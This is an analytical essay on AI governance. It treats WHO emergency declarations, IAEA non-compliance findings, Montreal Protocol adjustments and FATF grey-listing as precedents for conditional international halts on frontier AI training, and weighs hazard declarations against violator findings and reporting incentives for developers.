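# International emergency declarations and compliance findings as precedents for AI halt triggers

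## What a halt trigger is and which international procedures resemble it

A halt trigger is a condition that parties agree on in advance and that obliges them to stop or limit specified AI training once someone with authority declares that it has been met. AI halt triggers have mostly not been put into practice. International bodies in other fields have made comparable declarations for decades: the World Health Organization (WHO) announces health emergencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds states in breach of nuclear obligations, the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls on illicit money. Some of those declarations came late and some had little effect, so they are worth studying for anyone designing or assessing an AI trigger.

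### Training, and a conditional stop

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT are very large sets of numbers. During training, a developer adjusts those numbers by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips. Inference is the use of the finished model. "Frontier" models are the largest and most capable of their day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes frontier training runs as rare events that last months, take up much of a company's computing power, and that only a few companies can afford. Their size is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. By his figures, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

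A stop on training need not switch off the models people already use. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two Berkeley professors who want a pause of about ten years, explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that chips designed only for inference could keep existing models running during the pause.

Proposals differ on when the stop would begin. The open letter of March 2023 called for laboratories to immediately pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop on demand, and later imposing a global moratorium, the "Halt". They concede that there may be no consensus on the need for a Halt, but think the ability to stop should be uncontroversial. A conditional halt also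 allows for this disagreement, since governments that disagree about whether the danger has arrived may still be able to agree on what would show that it has.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. Yet he also outlines US legislation that would create a domestic halt trigger. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei offers no values.

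Somebody has to declare such a condition met, mostly because it can't be measured directly. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, as Belfield notes, or even after releasing it. The company holds the evidence, experts can dispute any test, and every government has something to gain or lose from the answer. If the agreement doesn't say who decides, each party will decide for itself, and a party in a race has good reasons to conclude that the condition has not been met yet.

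On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government's AI Security Institute believes, though without certainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). A halt trigger could use much the same language, but no developer had to stop anything, because no agreement gives the institute's judgement that effect.

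### The parts of a declaration

Declaring looks like one act. It has several parts, and different people can perform them.

Somebody has to write the criteria, which may be a numerical threshold (in tonnes or FLOP, for example) or a description that requires judgement. Investigators then establish the facts, using whatever access the agreement allows. The declaring body makes the decision, and it may be a single official, or a board of states or all the parties together, acting under a voting rule.

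The decision's legal effect, meaning a change in what states must do, is separate from its consequences, meaning what governments, banks and companies do in response. The consequences can be severe even when there is no legal effect. The last part is review, which covers who looks at the declaration again, how often, and who can end it. Designers tend to specify review in too little detail, although parties may hesitate to accept a halt if they cannot see how it would end.

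### Four bodies that declare

The International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR, are binding rules on reporting and responding to health risks that cross borders. They allow the WHO Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General first. Declaring a PHEIC is a hazard declaration, an official statement that a dangerous situation exists, not a finding that anyone broke a rule.

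The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using accounting rules, inspections and other measures called safeguards. The Secretariat, which consists of the Director General and staff, verifies and reports. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, then makes a compliance finding by voting on whether a named state has met its obligations.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of listed chemicals. Its parties can change these limits by an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

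The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It is not based on a treaty. Its grey list names jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which have agreed to fix specified weaknesses by set dates. Its black list covers the most serious cases.

| | WHO: health emergency | IAEA: non-compliance | Montreal Protocol: adjustment | FATF: grey list |
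|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers facts | States notify; WHO staff assess, also using other sources | Secretariat, including inspectors | Expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics | Assessors from other jurisdictions and international bodies; a review group |
| Who decides | Director-General, after hearing the Emergency Committee | Board of Governors | Meeting of the Parties | Plenary of members |
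| Voting rule | None: one official decides | Majority of states present and voting | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting, with majorities among both developing and other parties | Consensus |
| Does it bind? | The declaration has official status; the recommendations that follow do not bind | The state must meet its existing obligations; the finding itself imposes no sanctions | Yes, on all parties | No |
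| What follows | Temporary recommendations on health measures, travel and trade | A call to remedy the breach; referral, meaning a report to the UN Security Council | New production and consumption limits | An action plan with deadlines; often extra checks by banks |
| How it ends | Director-General ends it after advice; recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed | No expiry date; the Board can close the matter by resolution | No expiry date; a later adjustment can replace it | Plenary removes the country after a site visit confirms reform |

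Among these procedures, greater legal force does not always bring greater practical effect. The FATF cannot legally compel anyone, yet a bank in London may treat a listed country's customers differently within weeks. The IAEA Board acts under a treaty, but its finding may not lead to sanctions, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto them.

### Three tests

The same three tests apply to every precedent.

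Whether a declaration was timely depends on how long the declaring body took to make it after it had evidence that met its criteria, or could have obtained that evidence with its existing powers. Counting from the first infection or the first hidden centrifuge would blame the declaring body for delays in fact-finding. Those delays also matter, but they need a different remedy.

To judge whether the body followed its criteria, an outsider can compare the reasons it gave with the written criteria. The failure to look for is politicization, in which the body decides according to the interests of states or officials instead of the agreed criteria. Because motives are hard to prove, the best evidence an outsider can get is usually two similar cases with different outcomes.

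Whether a declaration or finding was believed and acted on should be judged by what governments did, with little weight given to statements of support. For example, the WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments waited until March to take strong measures.

A declaring body can also miss an alarm, by declaring a real condition too late for the response to help or not at all, or raise a false alarm, by declaring a condition that does not exist. A declaration followed by little harm was not necessarily a false alarm, because most criteria concern the risk at the time and the response may have prevented the harm.

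A lower threshold for declaring reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Let *p* be the probability that the condition holds, *M* the loss from a missed alarm and *F* the loss from a false one. Declaring is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). The threshold is 10% if the loss from a missed alarm is nine times the loss from a false one, and 50% if the losses are equal. Two governments can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree on whether to declare, because one of them would lose more from a halt. This calculation does not include the possibility that each false alarm makes people less ready to believe the next alarm.

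### How much precedent can prove

The WHO declared only eight public health emergencies of international concern between 2009 and 2024, and by 2025 the IAEA Board had found only six states in non-compliance. The FATF has listed far more countries, enough for some statistics, but its listings concern money laundering and terrorist financing, which are far removed from AI.

All four procedures come from fields where states managed to agree on a procedure, so they are not a random sample. States have not reached such an agreement on autonomous weapons. UN discussions began in 2013, and in November 2026 governments settled for two more years of talks without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Such failures leave no declarations to study, so a survey of declarations will make international agreement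 look easier than it is.

The hardest problem in measuring a declaration's effect is that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For example, a country that reforms its banking laws after a grey listing might have done so anyway, and a disease that fades after a PHEIC might have faded without one.

Despite these limits, the precedents offer evidence about how such procedures work. One case is enough to show that a procedure can fail in a particular way or that states will accept a particular rule, but not how often either would happen with AI. Any percentage based on eight emergencies deserves suspicion.

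### Objections to the nuclear analogy

AI proposals often use the IAEA as a model. Belfield outlines an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules much as the IAEA monitors reactors. There are three main objections.

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima. Goldberg, introducing his interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, says that perceptions of AI diverge sharply, particularly between the developed and developing worlds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so governments could support it for different reasons. That argument works better for an immediate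 halt than for a conditional one, because governments with different fears will want different triggers.

Another objection is that software is intangible. Uranium has to be mined and enriched, while anyone who holds a finished model can copy it like any other file. Belfield proposes controlling the training instead of the file. Training needs enormous, visible data centres and chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. By comparison, he counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development.

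Belfield makes a good case that inspectors could find a training run, but a weaker one that they could tell whether it is dangerous. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and AI has no equivalent figure. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they expect better algorithms to get more capability from the same computation. Belfield accepts that major algorithmic advances, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

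The IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the agency's Board had found it in non-compliance. Defenders can point out that the agency learned from Iraq. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Belfield stresses that the nuclear regime took decades to build, in increments. AI may not allow that much time. Still, this record is a much stronger argument against copying the IAEA wholesale than against studying it, and most of the lessons about making declarations come from its failures.

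### What exists as of December 2026

No binding international halt trigger for AI appears to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to a worldwide treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which non-European states can also join. Each party would assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, so the convention has no common declaring body. It also does not single out training. The public record suggests that it is not in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows one, by the European Union in May 2026. The EU's AI Act is binding in 27 countries and lets the European Commission require a developer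 to withdraw a model from the market, but that power concerns sale and supply and is not an agreed condition for stopping training.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. Such a channel could one day be used to share the facts behind a declaration, but neither statement creates a duty to stop anything. President Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Six technology companies also signed a safety accord at the White House, but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it has no stated consequences for a firm that ignores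 it.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, a French-led declaration of November 2026, comes closest in substance to a halt trigger. Its company signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. But the declaration is non-binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists Britain's four proposed guardrails, which include incident reporting, independent checks on developers and the ability to step in when AI goes wrong, but not an agreed condition for halting training.

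## Choosing between declaring a hazard and naming a violator

Governments that want to agree on a condition for halting AI training have to decide whether to declare a hazard or name a violator. A hazard declaration, such as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), can require every party to stop, regardless of who caused the danger. A compliance finding, like those the IAEA Board makes, puts pressure on the state that failed to meet its obligations.

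A compliance finding requires a rule, proof that the rule applied to the state, and proof that the state broke it. The state can contest each of these. The WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without establishing who let the disease spread. But a hazard isn't always easier to prove than a violation. If large training runs were banned, inspectors could probably find one more easily than they could tell whether it was dangerous.

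A state facing a finding has strong reasons to obstruct inspectors and lobby the people who will vote. A hazard declaration gives that state less reason to resist, but one that stops all training gives everyone some reason to oppose it. It also burdens parties that did nothing to create the danger, whereas a finding mainly burdens the party that broke the rule. A state can end a finding by correcting its conduct, but a hazard may be impossible to remove. Knowledge of how to train a dangerous model does not fade as an epidemic does, so a halt based on a hazard would probably have to end when safeguards improve.

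The main reason to prefer the hazard model is that it should encourage states to report. A state can report an outbreak without admitting wrongdoing, but it invites punishment if it reports its own breach. This argument only works if hazard declarations carry no blame, and the WHO's experience gives good reason to doubt that.

### How other governments treated countries with outbreaks

Declaring a PHEIC does not legally accuse anyone, but governments have often put up barriers against the affected countries, usually against the WHO's advice. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers that the WHO had recommended against. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations*, argues that governments used them as political cover at home. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* reports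 that some countries stopped importing American pork, although cooked pork does not transmit the virus, and that some quarantined North Americans regardless of exposure. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40%, partly because travellers chose to stay away. The virus still became pandemic, according to *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*.

It is harder to tell whether the declaration itself provokes barriers, because declarations tend to come when outbreaks are getting worse. The West African Ebola outbreak is a better test than most because Guinea reported its first cases in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare a PHEIC until August. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) used newspapers and government documents to determine whether and when each of the 194 WHO member states imposed barriers. Of the 44 that did, only Bahrain and Gambia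 acted before the declaration, and almost half acted in the two weeks after it. With the number of Ebola cases held constant, 1.29 more countries a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times. Neither cases nor deaths were significantly associated with new barriers, and there was still an increase in those two weeks after controlling for media coverage.

This is good evidence that the declaration mattered, but it comes from a single outbreak, and other events also frightened governments. A second wave of barriers came in October, after the first transmission inside the United States.

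Rhymer and Speare (2016) found a higher total in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*. In March and April 2015 they searched government, travel and news websites and wrote to embassies, which gave them usable data on 187 states. Of these, 58 had exceeded or disregarded the WHO's recommendations, and 43 of the 58, including Australia and Canada, barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. The higher total probably reflects the later date and different definitions.

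During Covid-19, many governments restricted their borders before the WHO declared a PHEIC, so China would have faced restrictions even without a declaration. Worsnop's *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre* recorded the first border restriction of each of the 196 states bound by the IHR. Fifty-five acted before the declaration, 125 had acted before 29 February 2020, and all had by the end of March. But the declaration seems to have prompted others to act. In *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (2022), Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues found that the largest numbers of first restrictions came in the days after the PHEIC declaration and after the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. They controlled for the spread of the disease, media coverage and other key events. Several governments, including those of Japan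 and the United States, cited one of the two announcements as their reason.

The WHO's advice against restrictions had little force by comparison. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) reports that a senior Omani health official passed the advice on to a government committee on 3 February 2020. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

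Governments that closed their borders may have been trying to keep the virus out rather than accusing another country, and they had some grounds for thinking it would work. *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions Under International Law During COVID-19* (Forman and Habibi, 2022) cites a review of 62 studies in which cutting cross-border travel delayed outbreaks by up to 85 days, although the evidence was weak. From 29 February 2020, the WHO accepted that some restrictions could be useful for a time. However, Worsnop also found that nationalist governments were more likely to restrict their borders early, did so faster, and were slower to adopt measures at home. This pattern would be expected if they closed borders partly to associate the disease with foreigners.

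Omicron is the most troubling case for anyone who wants early reports. On 25 November 2021 South African scientists announced a new variant of the Covid-19 virus. The WHO named it Omicron the next day, and within days more than 30 countries had restricted travel to and from South Africa and other African states. Forman and Habibi note that the variant had reached Europe before South Africa detected it. South Africa's government called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in genomic sequencing. The report alone was enough to prompt the bans, since nobody had accused South Africa of breaking a rule and the WHO had not declared a new emergency.

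*Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* attributes only part of the loss of travel during the Ebola outbreak to decisions by states. Private decisions also contributed, and treaties between governments do not directly bind airlines or tourists.

### Article 43 of the International Health Regulations

The IHR are meant to protect countries that report. Article 43 contains the modern version of a nineteenth-century bargain in which states notify others of disease early and the others limit the harm they do to trade.

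The WHO's recommendations in a PHEIC are not binding, so a state may adopt "additional health measures". These must protect health at least as well as the WHO's recommendations, and must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would give adequate protection. The state must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO advice. If a measure refuses people or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must notify the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. It must review its measures within three months.

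Lawyers disagree about what this permits. In early 2020, 16 scholars of global health law, including Forman and Habibi, argued that many Covid-19 travel restrictions were unlawful because neither the science nor the WHO's advice supported them. Others replied that Article 43 leaves states considerable discretion, particularly when a virus is new. Forman and Habibi wrote in 2022 that the dispute remained unresolved.

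The WHO can ask a state for its reasons, judge whether they are sufficient, and publicly name states that ignore the rules. According to Worsnop, it has been inconsistent in asking for and judging reasons, and has avoided naming states. It depends on the same states for money and has few staff to administer the IHR. Most states probably broke at least the duty to notify in 2020, but neither their justifications nor the WHO's replies are public, so outsiders cannot check. The WHO's own advice has contributed to the problem. Worsnop, Nass and colleagues compared its travel and trade recommendations in seven PHEICs and found them so unclear and inconsistent that they were hard to relate to states' legal obligations.

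WHO did name some violators in *Additional health measures in relation to the COVID-19 outbreak* (2023), which listed eight countries that still required vaccination for entry, contrary to the IHR. Six of them were small Pacific island states. The rule also seems to have restrained Canada for a while. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* quotes the country's chief public health officer as saying early in the pandemic that "we'll be called to account if we do anything different".

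Worsnop and colleagues convincingly explain the general failure by distinguishing coordination problems from cooperation problems. Information can solve a coordination problem, because the governments want the same outcome and only need to know how to reach it. In a cooperation problem, each government would gain by not cooperating, and a warning can make matters worse if there is no penalty for ignoring the advice that comes with it. An AI halt would be a cooperation problem, since each government may want the others to stop while its own developers carry on.

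### Whether fear of restrictions deters reporting

From 1951, states had to notify the WHO of cholera, yellow fever and plague within 24 hours. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* reports that they often failed to do so because they feared the effect on travel and trade.

The most useful measurement comes from meningitis reporting in Africa. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, which gave those countries a reason not to report cases. In 1996 a new international scheme gave countries a reason to report, by supplying subsidised vaccine to those that could show an outbreak above a set threshold. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked reports from 54 African countries through both changes.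 Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year under the Saudi rules. Under the vaccine scheme the trend turned upwards, and about 6% more countries reported each year.

The fall is less certain than the rise. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the annual fall shrank to 3.4 percentage points and was only weakly statistically significant, while the rise remained. They also warn that an observational study cannot prove cause, and the WHO standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine scheme began. So the evidence that rewards encourage reporting is somewhat stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it.

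Reporting fell most in countries outside the "meningitis belt", the region historically prone to outbreaks. Countries inside the belt could not credibly claim to have no cases, so they had less to gain from staying silent. This matters a great deal for AI because actors are more tempted to conceal a problem when outsiders have no independent reason to suspect them.

Other work suggests the same thing but does not establish the size of the effect. *Concealing Disease* analyzed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness to report matters as well as weak surveillance. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that delays also varied with civil liberties and human development, which suggests that fear of trade losses is only part of the explanation. Forman and Habibi think the Omicron bans will very likely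 discourage other countries from reporting new variants, which is a reasonable prediction, but they did not measure this effect.

### Declarations of danger that point at someone

Some procedures mix the two models. Article 39 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to determine that a "threat to the peace" exists, even if no law has been broken. The Council can then impose measures that bind all UN members. In September 2014 it applied the term to Ebola, without accusing anyone. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat and required every state to pass laws against terrorists acquiring them. It has also used the term when sanctioning a single country, as it did after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

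This flexibility would suit an AI emergency that nobody foresaw. The Council could act against a dangerous training run without first proving that anyone had broken an agreement. But the determination is political, with hardly any criteria, and the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, can each veto it.

The WHO has faced a call to declare a PHEIC that would come close to accusing a government. In March 2026, the law professor Matthew Herder, Habibi and two others argued in The BMJ that the withdrawal of US health aid is itself a PHEIC. *US Withdrawal of Global Health Funding is ‘Public Health Emergency’* (Cullinan, 2026) sets out their reasoning. They read an "event" under the IHR as any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a government's policy can qualify. They cite a UNAIDS estimate that six million people could die of HIV-related causes by 2030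 if the aid does not resume. They argue that a declaration would help raise money and support governments that override drug patents.

Their reading is plausible, since the definition of a PHEIC turns on risk and does not exclude human causes. Its weak point, which they acknowledge, is that the definition requires a risk "through the international spread of disease", and much of the spread they expect has not happened yet. BMJ Group's *Experts call for global collaboration to mitigate the harms of US policy* notes that no political action by a single country has ever led to a PHEIC, and that the four accept that declaring one could provoke a further US backlash. They also call the US president and his administration "the worst public health emergency in the world". The larger problem is that if the Director-General adopted their argument, the United States would in effect be accused under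 a procedure with no charge to answer and no standard of conduct by which it could clear itself. Other governments might then treat the next PHEIC as a verdict too, and become more reluctant to report anything that might lead to one.

### A developer reports its own model

Suppose an agreement sets a capability line, and a developer finds in its own tests that its newest model has crossed it. The developer reports this to the declaring body. It has broken no rule, because the agreement does not forbid crossing the line and only attaches consequences to a declaration that someone has crossed it.

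Under the hazard model, the declaring body checks the tests and makes the declaration, and all developers in the participating states stop the specified training, including those far below the threshold. The developer that reported loses less than it might seem if existing models can keep running, because it can go on selling the most capable one while its rivals are unable to catch up. This makes reporting more attractive, but it also rewards the company that created the danger, as rivals will point out.

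Under the violator model, a developer that reports crossing the line has breached no duty, so nobody has to stop. To trigger a halt, the drafters would have to make crossing the line an offence. The developer that reported would then have to stop and bear the losses alone, while its competitors continued towards the same line, now knowing that it could be reached. The next developer to reach it would have good reason to keep quiet or to avoid running the test.

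Let *L* be what a developer loses by stopping, *K* the penalty for concealment, and *q* the probability that outsiders discover a crossing it has hidden. The developer loses *L* if it reports and *q*(*L* + *K*) on average if it stays silent, because if caught it has to stop and pay the penalty as well. A developer that cares only about these losses will report when *q* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *K*). Suppose the penalty is 50, and the developer loses 10 under the hazard model, where everyone stops, and 30 under the violator model, where it stops alone. It then reports if the chance of discovery is above about 17% under the hazard model, but only if it is above 37.5% under the violator model. These figures are invented, but in general, the more a developer loses by reporting, the better outside detection has to be.

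Without a penalty, *K* is zero and the developer reports only if discovery is certain. The hazard model therefore needs a duty to report and a finding against those who breach it, because the absence of blame is not enough. A reward for reporting would also help, as the vaccine did with meningitis. A reward worth 4 in the same units would lower the threshold under the hazard model from 17% to 10%.

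The travel bans suggest that the loss of 10 may be too low. Customers might leave the developer that reported, investors might sell, and foreign governments might ban its products, even though the declaration named no violator. If those reactions raised the developer's loss to 30, the hazard model would lose its advantage. Keeping the developer's name confidential would not help much, because so few companies train frontier models that outsiders could probably guess which one had reported.

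### Starting a halt with a hazard and policing it with findings

The parties could use both approaches in sequence. They would first accept standing duties to test their AI models and report the results. When the evidence showed that a model had crossed the threshold, a hazard declaration would start the halt for everyone, without a finding against the developer that reported it. Compliance findings would then deal with states that let training continue during the halt or let a crossing stay hidden.

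Under this arrangement, before the halt the declaring body must judge whether a danger exists, but it need not establish fault. After the halt, inspectors need to show only that a prohibited training run took place after a known date, not that it was dangerous.

Sceptics can object that the IHR already work in this order, with a PHEIC declared first and states then held to their duties under Article 43, and that enforcement has mostly failed. This is a serious objection, but enforcement failed because the duties were vague and the WHO had few staff and hardly any sanctions. An AI agreement could have precise duties and inspectors. It would need both in place before the first declaration, because governments are unlikely to accept new constraints during a crisis. Even in the calmer negotiations over the 2005 regulations, Worsnop notes, some states did not want the WHO's recommendations to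 bind them without exception.

If the two steps are linked, governments will also contest the hazard declaration itself because findings may follow, and a state whose developers are ahead will contest it hardest. The declaring body would then face much of the resistance that the hazard model was supposed to avoid. A declaration may also provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop, as a PHEIC seems to have done with border closures. Developers will use any gap between the announcement and the halt to finish their runs. An immediate halt would prevent this, but rivals would still have learned that the capability is within reach.

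Finally, a compliance finding has to name a violator, and evidence of cheating can emerge before anyone has identified one. Scientists detected new emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, before anyone had established where they came from. If the same happened during an AI halt, complying parties would have to keep their own training stopped without knowing which party was cheating, and some might refuse.

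## Writing criteria as fixed numbers or as expert judgement

The written criteria for declaring a hazard can use words, which experts then have to interpret, or numbers, which investigators can check. The International Health Regulations (IHR) define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in words, while famine analysts use figures for food, malnutrition and deaths. Both systems date from the mid-2000s, and each also uses a good deal of the other's method.

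### The definition of a PHEIC

Under Article 1 of the International Health Regulations, a public health emergency of international concern is "an extraordinary event" that poses "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and may require a coordinated international response.

The argument that the withdrawal of US health aid is a PHEIC relied on the breadth of the word "event". "Disease" is also broad. It covers any medical condition that could do significant harm to humans, whatever its origin, so a chemical leak or a laboratory accident could qualify. A "public health risk" is a likelihood of harm, but the IHR give no figure for how likely the harm must be, and they do not define "extraordinary". The last element, a potential need for international coordination, excludes very little because almost any outbreak that crosses a border could meet it. The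 definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries.

By definition, an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) only once the WHO Director-General has determined that it is one. An outbreak is not legally a PHEIC before then, even if critics argue that it met the conditions weeks earlier.

### From a local report to a declaration

Annex 2 of the IHR contains a more mechanical test, but for an earlier decision. Governments use it to decide whether they must tell the WHO about an event on their territory. They answer four questions:

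- Does the event have a serious effect on people's health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other governments likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

A government that answers yes to at least two of the four questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers require notification. For a few diseases, a single case is enough and the government can skip the questions. *Global Public Health Security* lists smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype.

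The count is exact, but each answer is a judgement. If other governments are likely to close their borders, the question about restrictions strengthens a government's duty to notify just when it is more tempted to stay silent.

Under the IHR, a government that knows too little to answer the questions should still keep the WHO advised. The WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government refuses the WHO's help in assessing the event, and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states.

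Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider information from the affected states, the Annex 2 test, the Emergency Committee's advice and the scientific evidence before deciding whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General must also assess the risk to human health, the risk of international spread and the risk of interference with traffic. The article does not weight these factors, and none is decisive alone. The Director-General must consult the affected government, and if the two do not agree within 48 hours, the decision goes ahead through the Emergency Committee procedure. Article 12 sets no deadline for the decision itself.

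### An alarm with two levels

Until September 2025, the WHO could either declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) or not, with no formal level of alert in between. The Covid-19 Emergency Committee complained about this "restrictive and binary nature" in January 2020, when it was not yet ready to recommend a declaration. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) traces the idea of a lower level to a 2015 panel on the response to Ebola. Some governments later proposed a traffic-light system, and a negotiating draft of new amendments to the International Health Regulations included an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC.

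Governments dropped the lower level and added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". A PHEIC qualifies if it is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely to and within several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of each is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before the harm occurs. The event must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

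Zhang and Guo think the governments chose well. They argue that a lower alert would not have raised money, since even a full PHEIC for mpox did not bring fair access to vaccines, and that the WHO already circulates early warnings through its websites. They expect more from the higher level. A 2021 review found that most countries substantially increased their Covid-19 measures only after the WHO used the word "pandemic". Once the separate Pandemic Agreement is in force, a pandemic emergency would also activate its provisions on procurement, technology transfer and pathogen sharing.

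The argument about money is weaker than it looks, because the mpox example counts against PHEICs in general as much as against a lower alert. A lower level would also have given a divided committee something to recommend other than waiting. The new level does not help such a committee, because the Director-General can reach it only by declaring a PHEIC.

It also does not apply everywhere. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada, initially rejected the amendments that created it. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

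### How committees have applied the definition

Emergency Committees publish a statement after each meeting. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 of these statements, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first months of Covid-19, and recorded which elements of the definition each one cited. The committees often failed to explain which elements the event had met.

In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) extended the analysis to 101 statements issued by ten committees between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with events that became PHEICs. Hemmat read and coded every statement by hand, without a checklist prepared in advance, and all three then agreed on the themes.

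WHO emergency committees have given different weight to similar facts. The MERS committee cited the lack of established human-to-human transmission as a reason not to declare an emergency, while the Covid-19 committee accepted that such transmission was happening but at first did not recommend a declaration. The Zika committee cited "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason to declare one. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee agreed that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but advised against a declaration because formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month later it changed its advice, partly because it thought the world was paying too little attention.

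The definition includes neither the usefulness of a declaration nor the world's attention. An event can require coordination whether or not a declaration would add to it, so it would be a strained reading for a defender to argue that both factors bear on whether the event may "require a coordinated international response".

The statements have grown longer, from an average of 1,020 words before Covid-19 to 2,992 afterwards. The mpox committee in 2022 was the first to work through all three elements explicitly, but its members still disagreed, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC without the committee's backing. Publishing reasons lets outsiders see where experts differ but doesn't settle the disagreement. When the same committee advised ending the emergency in 2023, its statement contained no comparable discussion of the elements.

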